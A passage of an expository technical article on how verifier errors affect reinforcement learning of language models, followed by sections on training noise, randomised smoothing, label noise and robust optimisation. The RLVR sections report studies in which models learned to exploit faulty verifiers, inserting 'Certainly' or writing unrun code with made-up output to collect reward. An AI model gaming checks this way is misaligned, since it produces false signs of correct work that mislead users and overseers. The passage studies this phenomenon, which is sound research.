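Part of the improvement was in formatting rather than programming. Plesner and colleagues left one penalty free of noise, a deduction for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn to present its code correctly. When half the groups were inverted, the test results carried no information on average, but the best reward still averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 before training.

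### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key for a question is fixed noise, so training on the question again does not average out the error. The verifier rejects every right answer, so *a* is 1, and it accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. *J* is then −*b*, which is negative whenever the model sometimes gives the matching answer. If 30% of the keys in a training set are wrong, the average *J* is at least 0.4, but training pushes the model towards a wrong answer on 30% of the questions.

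In 2025 Rulin Shao and others reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys scored within 5% of one trained on correct keys on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined the wrong keys, which were answers by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checking program had marked wrong. Some were right, because the program had missed equivalent ways of writing an answer and some problems had several valid solutions.

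Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers and a second model to compare them with the supposedly wrong keys. They removed 16.4% of the keys, leaving 12,769 problems. They checked 100 decisions by hand and found no mistakes, so the error rate of the comparison is probably below 3%.

Training on the remaining wrong answer keys gave lower accuracy than training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC competition. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so all the improvement beyond good formatting had come from correct keys.

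Removing the right keys may not explain all of the difference from the earlier result, because the two teams ran their experiments separately. Zhu and Kang also do not state how many runs they did per setting. Two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so a 10-point gap there is about six problems, and the agreement across tests is more convincing than any one figure.

The wrong keys were easy to learn because they were the starting model's own mistakes, answers it already tended to give. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys, and the variety of its answers declined faster. When the model was allowed several attempts at each problem, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

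Keys chosen at random from the whole numbers up to 1,000 lowered accuracy more, to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. So large a loss is surprising, because a random key seldom matches any answer and *J* is only slightly below zero. Group normalisation may contribute, since a single accidental match among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9.

The results of Plesner and colleagues and of Zhu and Kang conflict less than their titles suggest. With 10% noise, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, well within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' estimates. With 50% noise, wrong answer keys lowered the MATH-500 score by a little over 3 points, while inverting half the groups lowered the best reward by 30 points. Inversion at that rate removes the information from every question, whereas wrong keys leave half the questions marked correctly.

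Longer training can make up for rewards that are inverted at random, with a fresh draw each time, if the inversion rate is below 50%, but it can't make up for wrong answer keys. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model trained only on wrong answer keys peaked after about 200 updates and then got worse, while the one trained on correct keys kept improving until about 600.

### Why standard corrections did not help

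If the error rates are known, each reward *r* can be corrected to (*r* − *b*)/*J*, where *b* is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and *J* is the rate at which it accepts right answers minus *b*. A right answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. But group normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this correction exactly. Rescaling after normalisation is equivalent to taking larger training steps.

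Larger steps can compensate for slow learning, but they also push the model harder towards a wrong key. This may be why Zhu and Kang saw so little benefit from a published correction, even though they gave it the true share of wrong keys. With half the keys wrong, the correction and four other modified training methods all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct keys.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors, using BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand, found 372 faulty and corrected them. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The correction for noise again brought no consistent improvement, so in this case a few days of checking data would have helped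 more than any of the algorithms.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A wrong entry in the answer key affects one question, but other systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer that a model can reproduce on any question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models that initially answered about 20% of the sums correctly, using new sums at every step.

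| Verifier's error | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
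| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the outcomes as delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors caused delay, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused only delay, because the models could learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

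The plateaus occurred because the verifier eventually gave almost every answer the same reward. When it accepted any answer within 10%, the models soon learned to get that close. After about 50 steps nearly every answer passed, so the advantages were zero and training no longer pushed the models towards exact arithmetic. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the models put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, and again almost every answer passed.

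The word "python" led to collapse because of the habits that came with it. The models wrote a short program, which they could not run, and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. The verifier rewarded this every time, and the models stopped doing the arithmetic. Collapse occurred in all three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Why a low initial error rate is no guarantee

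A false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers a model currently writes. Suppose answers containing the trigger word always earn a reward of 1, while other answers earn 1 only when they are right, perhaps a fifth of the time. If 5% of the model's wrong answers contain the word, the false-positive rate is 5% and *J* is 0.95, which looks excellent. But training makes the word more common because it earns more reward, until nearly every wrong answer contains it and the false-positive rate approaches 100%.

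*J* cannot become negative during this collapse, because the verifier accepts every right answer, so *a* is zero and *J* = 1 − *b*. Rad and colleagues' threshold therefore does not predict the collapse. It rests on the assumption that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, but this verifier always accepts some wrong answers and rejects the rest.

Right answers without the trigger also earn 1, so the outcome depends partly on whether the model learns to use the trigger before it learns to solve the problems. Once it can solve them, the trigger offers no further advantage. Egashira and colleagues tested this with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. They measured how common each phrase was at the start and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it.

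| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases were about equally correlated with wrong answers, but only the more common one caused collapse. The collapsed model ended up repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase, instead of solving the sum. The rarer phrase gradually disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly. Phrases correlated with right answers produced plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because they became more common along with correct solutions.

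A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one and restricted it to allow errors on only one side, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers, yet the models trained with it were less accurate. A one-sided allowance teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate, which doesn't happen when errors on both sides are accepted because they favour neither direction.

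The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training was close to normal, presumably because a right answer then earned twice as much reward on average as the trick.

Model judges can make exploitable errors of this kind because superficial features of an answer sometimes sway them. In 2025 Yuzhen Huang and others found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but easier to exploit during training. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with two model judges, one run each. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the reward under real tests ended at 0.869, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This looks like exploitation, but Plesner and colleagues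 did not identify a trick the model had learned.

### How correctness can fall while reward rises

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a general account of this pattern. It assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer, and divides answers into right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share of right answers is *P* × (1 − *q*), where *P* is the share of answers the verifier accepts and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *P* rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward rises but the share of right answers falls from 45% to 42%.

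Whether *q* grows depends on how the model's parameters affect the three groups. Let *s*_R, *s*_E and *s*_N be the directions in which the parameters should move to make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that *q* grows exactly when

(*s*_E − *s*_R) · (*s*_R − *s*_N) + *q* × |*s*_E − *s*_R|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with *q* if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can speed up their own growth.

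The simplest case is a model with one adjustable preference for each group. The first term is then −1 and the second 2*q*, so the ratio of accepted errors to right answers grows once accepted errors are the more common of the two. This happens because training reinforces the more common kind more often, as the model writes more of it. If 80% of answers are accepted errors, 5% are right and 15% are rejected, further training makes right answers rarer even though the verifier accepts every one of them. In a neural network, the same parameters influence all three groups, so the ratio can start to grow before or after accepted errors outnumber right answers.

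Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor with only the training record is guaranteed to identify which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts both answer A and answer B to a question, and only one is right. The rewards, updates and final model are the same whichever it is. No adjustment based on that record is guaranteed to reduce accepted wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

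The remedy is to check some of the accepted answers properly, which provides information from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues designed a correction based on such audits, and report that it reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the number of right answers in their experiments, including one with a language model. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the faulty verifier's effect on training.

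Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse with "python" took one step in two. The models often kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Since the faulty verifier then accepted everything, only the perfect verifier's steps still affected what the models learned. For a task where a proper check takes an expert an afternoon, even one step in ten could be too expensive.

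### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, so their results cannot show how often ordinary verifiers cause plateaus or collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of Python problems with about three tests per problem. Another project has written about 105 extra tests for each problem. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same 250 problems and five runs of 400 steps each. For the final evaluation, Zhang used the extra tests to mark both sets of models on other problems.

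The original tests rewarded many wrong programs, so the rewards during training were 8.4 points too high. The final accuracy of models trained with those tests was only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on this drop was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set before the experiment. The bound also stayed below the margin in two other families of small models.

This is strong evidence against the idea that systematic false positives always do serious damage. Many of the errors were real. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs counted as wrongly rewarded in the first family and confirmed that about 48% contained faults. The others failed the extra tests for reasons that did not prove them wrong.

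The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong programs, so the models seem not to have learned any general trick. This is probably because a program that wrongly passes three tests for one problem does not help with the next, whereas "python" worked on every sum. If so, a reward error is more dangerous when one habit can exploit it across many tasks, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

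Zhang also found a way to predict where the rewards would be wrong that takes little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with higher counts tended to have more wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The count can be used to find tests that need repair, but not to predict how much harm they will do if left unrepaired.

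### What small models and short tasks leave open

Most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters and tasks that take a few lines of code or arithmetic. On the arithmetic task, sampling the untrained Qwen model's words less randomly raised its accuracy from 21% to 53%, so some of the improvement in training may come from using an existing skill more consistently. Noise might affect the learning of a new skill differently.

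Larger models could be either safer or more vulnerable. They give more correct answers at the start of training, which helps them learn correct solutions before they learn to use a trigger. But they can also produce a wider range of answers, including ones that exploit errors a small model would never find. One small model in Egashira and colleagues' tests was unaffected by the "python" error because it never wrote the word.

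A verifier can miss more in longer tasks. Zhang cites research on long programming tasks in which the shortfall in verification grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. The length of training matters too, since exploitation that does not grow over 400 steps could still grow over 40,000.

Tests of larger models give no sign that size removes the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way as the smaller ones, and faulty database queries lowered the accuracy of models with up to 685 billion parameters. But the first experiment used planted errors and the second used only 600 training examples, so neither shows how much accuracy a large model loses in ordinary training with the verifiers developers use.

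## Training noise that makes a system more robust

The argument for fragility assumes that a system can raise its score by matching the noise. If the noise changes at every step, no setting can match it for long, so training favours the settings that the noise disturbs least, which have the best average score. This is the strongest objection to a general link between noise and brittleness, because here noise makes the system more robust. The random marking errors in language model training are a milder example, because they average out and mostly just slow the training.

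### Input noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding noise to a neural network's inputs during training has the same effect as adding a penalty to its loss. A linear formula is enough to show why. Suppose it predicts *y* as *w*·*x*, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. At every step, training adds fresh noise ε to the inputs, with mean zero and variance *s*² for each input, independent of everything else. The squared error is then

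(*y* − *w*·*x* − *w*·ε)² = (*y* − *w*·*x*)² − 2(*y* − *w*·*x*)(*w*·ε) + (*w*·ε)².

The middle term averages zero because the noise does. In the last term, products of the noise in two different inputs also average zero, and the square of the noise in each input averages *s*². This leaves

average loss = (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + *s*² × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …).

For a linear formula, the extra term is the penalty used in ridge regression, and the result is exact at any noise level. For a neural network, the penalty applies to the slope of the output with respect to each input, so it discourages large responses to small input changes. Bishop noted that developers can minimise the penalised loss directly instead of adding noise. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalence for networks as holding for small noise and unlimited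 data.

The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it discourages reliance on any single input. Suppose ten gauges record the same rainfall. A formula with a weight of 1 on one gauge has a penalty of *s*². A formula with a weight of 0.1 on each gauge makes the same predictions, but its penalty is a tenth as large. If the gauge used by the first formula later reads 5 units too high, that formula's prediction is wrong by 5 and the second's by 0.5.

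The same penalty can repair the agronomist's formula, which predicted well on ordinary fields but was vulnerable to an adversary. That formula had 10,000 useless inputs that barely vary. Suppose she adds fresh noise to all 10,001 inputs at every training step and uses clean readings after training. The table shows approximate results.

| Standard deviation of training noise | Rainfall's share of its proper weight | Error on new fields | Error after the worst push of length 1 |
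|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.02 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 1.02 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 78% | 1.19 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 49% | 2.03 | 3.4 |

Noise of 0.5 barely reduces accuracy and removes most of the vulnerability. It is much larger than the natural variation in the useless inputs, so the formula can no longer use them to reproduce the errors in the yields. Stronger noise also makes the formula rely less on rainfall. Not every problem has a noise level that works this well, since Hao and Zhang proved that in some settings no ridge penalty keeps both kinds of error small.

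The repair works only if she draws new noise each time she uses the readings in training. If she added noise of 0.5 once and reused the same altered readings throughout, the formula could use that fixed noise to fit all 100 yields exactly. It would then give rainfall only about 14% of its proper weight, and its error on new fields would be about 4.

Input noise gives less protection against spurious features, because the penalty it imposes spreads weight across inputs regardless of which ones carry signal. In the two-input classifier described earlier, the stable input has noise of 2 and the spurious one has noise of 0.5. Adding fresh noise of 2 to both inputs during training raises the stable input's share of the weight from 6% to 35%. Accuracy after the spurious link reverses rises from 3% to 34%, while accuracy in the original conditions falls from 98% to 90%. Even unlimited noise could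 only make the two weights equal, which would give 50% accuracy after a reversal.

### Domain randomisation and randomised smoothing

Engineers who train robots in simulation often randomise settings such as friction, mass and lighting before each training run. This technique, domain randomisation, prevents the robot from adapting to one particular simulated world, but it guarantees little about performance in any one real environment, because training improves average performance over all the settings. If real conditions make up a share *q* of those settings, the failure rate there is at most the average failure rate divided by *q*. A robot that fails in 1% of simulated runs could therefore fail half the time in conditions that make up 2% of the settings. This limit does not apply to conditions outside the simulated range, where the failure rate could be higher still.

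Randomised smoothing adds noise when the system is in use. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and one answer wins with probability *P*, which is more than a half. Then no change to the input shorter than

*s* × Φ⁻¹(*P*)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*P*) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal quantity falls with probability *P*.

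The proof bounds how much a change of length *r* can affect the vote. The change moves the cloud of noisy copies by *r*, and the old and new clouds overlap. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that the classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that classifier, the winning class's probability falls from *P* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*P*) − *r*/*s*), which stays above a half until *r* reaches the limit.

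With noise of 0.5, an answer that wins 90% of the votes is safe against any change shorter than 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 1.16. The guarantee covers only stability, so a smoothed classifier can consistently give the same wrong answer. The user has to estimate *P* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. More noise increases *s* but also obscures the input, which usually lowers *P*.

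Smoothing cuts the adversarial risk from 18% to zero for the classifier that outputs "yes" at ten isolated mislabelled points and "no" everywhere else. Noisy copies of an input almost never land exactly on those points, so the smoothed classifier outputs "no" everywhere.

### Label noise and simpler models

Boner and colleagues proved that random errors in the labels can also act as a penalty. Suppose a model's error rate on correctly labelled data is *L*, and each label flips with probability ρ, which is less than a half. The model's apparent error rate is then

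*L*(1 − ρ) + (1 − *L*)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*L*.

Suppose training minimises this error rate plus λ*R*, where *R* measures the model's complexity and λ is the price of complexity. The constant ρ does not affect the choice of model. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ shows that training chooses the same model as it would on the original labels with a complexity price of

λ / (1 − 2ρ).

For example, let *R* be the number of leaves, or final categories, in a decision tree, and let the penalty be 0.01 per leaf. With the original labels, an extra leaf is worth adding if it cuts the error rate by more than 1 percentage point. If 30% of labels flip, the leaf has to cut the error rate on the original labels by more than 2.5 points.

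The theorem applies to any type of model, but its other assumptions are restrictive. Every label must have the same chance of flipping, training must count mistakes directly, and it must already penalise complexity. If the penalty's weight λ is zero, dividing it by 1 − 2ρ changes nothing. The result also concerns the average over all possible flips, whereas a real dataset contains one fixed draw of the noise, which a flexible model can fit.

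Boner and colleagues approximated the average in their experiments by combining 250 copies of each dataset, each with different labels flipped. They used records of criminal reoffending and loan defaults, and flipped up to 30% of the labels. The best trees became smaller as the noise increased, as predicted, while accuracy on correctly labelled test data stayed very stable.

A simpler model is not necessarily more robust. Boner and colleagues also proved that whenever label noise leads to a simpler model, that model fits the original data less well. The pattern it leaves out may be due to chance, or it may be weak but real. They argue that noisy fields such as criminal justice should favour simple models, because these are easier to check and lose little accuracy. Those are good reasons to prefer simple models, but they do not show that such models will be more robust to a distribution shift.

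Label noise also makes good features harder to tell from mediocre ones. Features are often measured by how often they rank a random positive example above a random negative one. Boner and colleagues proved that, for balanced data, flipping a fraction ρ of the labels multiplies the expected difference between two features on a version of this measure by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of labels flipped, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.12. They see this as one reason why many different models can perform about equally well on noisy data. The smaller gap could also make a spurious feature easier to mistake for one of the best.

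### The Indoor-Training Effect

Fresh noise in training does not always help a learner, even one that will face the same noise in use. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that learned simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. One group was trained and tested with noise, while the other trained without noise and first met it in the test. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basic strokes better indoors, even if the match will be outdoors in the wind.

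The noise changed the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Before every game, the researchers added a small random number to each probability and rescaled the results so that they summed to one. Events that were impossible under the normal rules could then occasionally happen, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square.

Bono and colleagues created 60 variants of the games by changing the layouts, the strength of the noise and the behaviour of the opponents. For each comparison, they averaged the results of 500 agents that had each trained for 1,000 games. In several variants, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy games than agents trained with it. This happened with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods, and also when the change had a clear meaning in the game, such as ghosts that could teleport.

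The paper does not report how many of the 60 variants showed the effect, so it is unclear whether most of them did. The differences were statistically significant, but with 500 agents in each group, even a small difference would be.

The effect failed in some variants, and exploration seems to be part of the reason. Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of situation and action each agent had tried. Where both groups had tried nearly the same combinations, the agents trained without noise did at least as well as those trained with it. Where the combinations differed, the agents trained with noise tended to do better, presumably because the others had not practised some of the situations that noise creates.

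The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing variants, and part of it is confusing. The paper reports a correlation of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the lead of the agents trained without noise. Under the paper's definitions, these positive values would mean that different exploration helped those agents. This is most likely a sign error, but even with the sign reversed, the correlations would leave most of the variation unexplained.

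If the agents trained with noise had learned the best strategy for the noisy game, agents trained without noise could not have beaten them at it, so the effect must come from imperfect learning. The agents moved each estimate 5% of the way towards the latest result, so random outcomes kept disturbing what they had already learned. Training without noise would avoid this disturbance, although the experiments did not isolate the cause.

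These games were small enough for the researchers to list every possible state. A supplementary test on Pac-Man with neural networks gave similar results, but Bono and colleagues say the effect still needs testing in real environments and with modern learning methods. Where it occurs, the effect supports only half of the fragility argument, because noise made training less effective but agents trained in quiet conditions were not brittle when they encountered noise.

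### Whether training noise should match noise in use

Analogue computer chips could run neural networks with less energy, but imprecise components would alter the networks' weights. Engineers usually prepare for this by adding noise of the expected strength to the weights during training. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues tested whether stronger noise would work better. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, drawing fresh noise for each batch of images and scaling it to the size of the weights.

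| Noise in use | Accuracy after training without noise | Accuracy after training with matching noise | Best accuracy (training noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 79.31% | 79.31% (0) |
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.64% | 77.65% (0.05) |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 75.82% | 76.26% (0.05) |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 70.43% | 71.04% (0.06) |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 59.39% | 61.36% (0.08) |

Whenever the networks faced noise in use, they performed best if they had been trained with stronger noise. But most of the benefit came from training with any suitable noise. When the noise level in use was 0.05, training at that same level added 14 points of accuracy, and training with stronger noise added only another 0.6. Across noise levels, the extra gain from stronger training noise ranged from 0.01 to 1.97 points, and each figure averages only three trained networks. At the highest noise level, accuracy varied by nearly 3 points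 between draws of the test noise, so the case for stronger training noise depends on the pattern across noise levels.

Jacobson and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the expected loss under noise in use. The bound is the sum of the training loss under stronger noise and a term that shrinks as the training noise grows. It can therefore be lowest when the training noise is stronger than the noise expected in use. This makes the experimental result plausible but does not prove it, because reducing the upper bound does not necessarily reduce the loss itself.

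Starting with strong noise also made training harder. When Jacobson and colleagues started without noise and raised it gradually, accuracy at the highest noise level rose from 61.36% to 65.27%. This fits the tennis analogy, although the noise here was in the network's weights, not its surroundings.

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced a share of the pixels in MNIST digits with random values, drawn afresh each time a training image appeared. For each level of corruption in the test images, training at about the same level worked best. When the test level was unknown, training with about 65% of pixels replaced gave the best average result.

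The networks could learn from images far too corrupted for people to recognise. With over 90% of each training image corrupted but every label correct, they still classified clean digits, characters and clothing much better than chance. Each image kept the same corruption throughout training, but the corruption differed from image to image, so it could average out across the thousands of examples in each class.

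Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule that extremely wide networks follow when almost all the signal is gone. To a first approximation, such a network compares a new image with the average training image of each class and chooses the closest match. If *p* is the share of each image that is corrupted, *d* the number of pixels, *N* the number of training images and *C* the number of classes, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

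(1 − *p*)² × *d* × *N*/*C*.

Raising the corruption from 90% to 95% halves the remaining signal and divides this ratio by four, so the network needs four times as many images to compensate. Experiments with networks of ordinary width closely matched the rule when at least 90% of each image was corrupted. The rule works well only if the classes' average images differ clearly, as they do for centred digits. Tahmassebpur and colleagues warn that their results do not show robustness to corruption on every dataset.

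These findings are consistent. With unlimited data and perfect learning, it is best to match the training noise to the noise in use, because training then optimises for the conditions of use. When data is scarce, extra noise can help. For the agronomist's formula with 80 inputs and 100 fields, fresh training noise of about 0.9 cuts the error on clean new fields from 5.2 to about 2.2. With unlimited fields, the same noise would raise the error from 1.00 to 1.11, because the formula would not overfit and the noise would only weaken its reliance on rainfall. Imperfect learning can favour less noise, as it seems to have done in the games.

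### When noise helps and when it harms

The table separates results with a mathematical proof from those that researchers have only observed.

| Noise tends to help if | It tends to harm if | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training redraws the input noise at every step | The system can fit a single fixed draw | Proved for linear models; for networks, the proof that fresh noise helps stability needs small noise and plentiful data |
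| Label errors are equally likely everywhere and training penalises complexity | Label errors follow a pattern, or nothing penalises complexity | Proved that random errors favour simpler models on average; greater robustness not proved |
| Many examples share the same signal but have different noise | Examples are few, or class averages look alike | Derived approximately for extremely wide networks; observed in ordinary ones on three simple image collections |
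| Data are scarce and the system would otherwise overfit | Data are plentiful and conditions in use are quiet | Proved for linear regression; observed for noise in network weights |
| The system can still learn the task through the noise | Noise disrupts learning more than it prepares the system for use | Only observed, mainly in small games |
| The noise resembles the changes expected in use | A spurious link reverses | Proved for the two-input classifier; matching only observed in networks |

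Randomised smoothing is the only method described here that gives a guarantee for a particular input to an ordinary trained network, because its proof does not depend on how the network learned.

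## Robust optimisation and its costs

Fresh training noise can make a system less sensitive as a side effect. Robust optimisation makes this an explicit goal. The designer states the conditions the system might face, called the uncertainty set, and picks the design with the best worst case over that set. If *f*(*x*, *u*) is the cost of design *x* under conditions *u*, and *U* is the set, the problem is

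min over *x* of [ max over *u* in *U* of *f*(*x*, *u*) ].

Any constraints on the design must also hold for every *u* in *U*. Ordinary optimisation is the special case in which *U* contains only the expected conditions.

### Optimal solutions that stop working

Solving a linear program means finding the quantities that minimise a cost, subject to limits on weighted sums of those quantities. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 such problems from NETLIB, a test collection. They assumed that coefficients such as −8.598819 were measurements or forecasts accurate to only a few digits, and that simple fractions were exact.

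When the uncertain coefficients in 90 optimisation problems were changed by 0.01%, the solution that had been optimal violated some constraint by more than 50% of the required value in 13 of them. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, report that the worst violation, in a problem called PILOT4, was 210,000%. Solutions that allowed for errors of 0.1% were less than 1% worse than the ordinary optimum in every problem, while some that allowed for errors of 1% were up to 10% worse.

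Another constraint in PILOT4 requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, one term contributes about 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, leaving exactly 23.4. If those seven coefficients are all 0.1% larger than recorded, the sum falls by 105, about 450% of the required value. *Robust optimization*, a survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), gives the same 450% for errors of 0.01%, but the printed coefficients produce it only at 0.1%.

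The survey also describes an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring so that the antenna responds in one range of directions and as little as possible elsewhere. If the amplification is exact, the best design limits the unwanted response to 0.018, compared with a wanted response of about 1. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the amplification, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536. Such small errors can have this effect only if the rings' contributions total hundreds of thousands in magnitude but almost cancel one another.

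A robust design had an unwanted response of about 0.065 with or without those errors, 3.6 times the ordinary optimum's response without them. Robustness can therefore worsen performance when there are no errors, but the loss was very small for a framework of bars designed to carry one particular load. Engineers rate such a framework by its compliance under a load, which is lower for a more rigid structure. Under some loads only 1% as large as the planned one, the ordinary design's compliance was 17 times its value under the planned load. The robust design's compliance under the planned load was only 0.2% higher than the ordinary design's.

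### A plan for making a drug

*Robust Linear Optimization*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, includes a small problem that can be solved by hand. A company has $100,000 to spend on making a drug. Each batch sells for $6,200, costs $700 to process and needs 0.5 grams of an active ingredient. Material I costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the ingredient per kilogram. Material II costs $199.90 per kilogram and contains 0.02 grams. The original problem also includes a second drug and limits on labour, equipment and storage, but these do not affect the answer.

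A batch needs either 50 kilograms of material I, costing $5,000, or 25 kilograms of material II, costing $4,997.50. Material II is $2.50 cheaper per batch, so the ordinary optimum uses only that material. The company makes 17.55 batches and earns $8,820.

Now suppose the strength of material I can vary by 0.5% and that of material II by 2%. To be sure of having enough ingredient, the company needs 50.25 kilograms of material I per batch, costing $5,025, or 25.51 kilograms of material II, costing $5,099. Material I is now the better choice. The company makes 17.47 batches and earns $8,295 whatever the strength turns out to be.

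The table also includes a plan that switches to material I without buying extra. If the ingredient runs short, the company makes fewer batches. The last column assumes that each material is equally likely to be at its strongest or its weakest.

| Plan | Profit if the material is strong | Profit if it is weak | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum: 25 kg of II per batch | $8,820 | $6,889 | $7,854 |
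| 50 kg of I per batch | $8,772 | $8,289 | $8,531 |
| Robust optimum: 50.25 kg of I per batch | $8,295 | $8,295 | $8,295 |

Nearly all the protection comes from changing the material. The extra quarter of a kilogram raises the worst profit by $5 and lowers the average by $236. Robust optimisation still includes it because the method allows no constraint to be violated. That makes sense for a bridge that must not fall down, but not for a company that can sell fewer packs.

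### How much to guard against

A constraint that must hold for every *u* in a set is really an infinite list of constraints, but for simple sets it reduces to one. Suppose the constraint is Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *b* and each coefficient *a*ⱼ can be wrong by up to δⱼ. In the worst case every error raises the sum, so the robust version is

Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + Σ δⱼ|*x*ⱼ| ≤ *b*.

The second sum is a safety reserve. A. L. Soyster studied this version in 1973. It is often too cautious, because independent errors almost never all point in the worst direction. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore also used an ellipsoidal set, which replaces the reserve with

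Ω × √(Σ δⱼ²*x*ⱼ²),

where the designer chooses Ω.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget of uncertainty in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer picks a number Γ and guards against any Γ of the uncertain coefficients taking their worst values at once. The reserve is the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|*x*ⱼ|. Setting Γ to 0 gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to *n*, the number of uncertain coefficients, gives Soyster's. The robust problem is still a linear program, so computers can solve it quickly even when it is large.

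The budget also gives some protection when more than Γ coefficients change. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of violating the constraint is at most

e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)).

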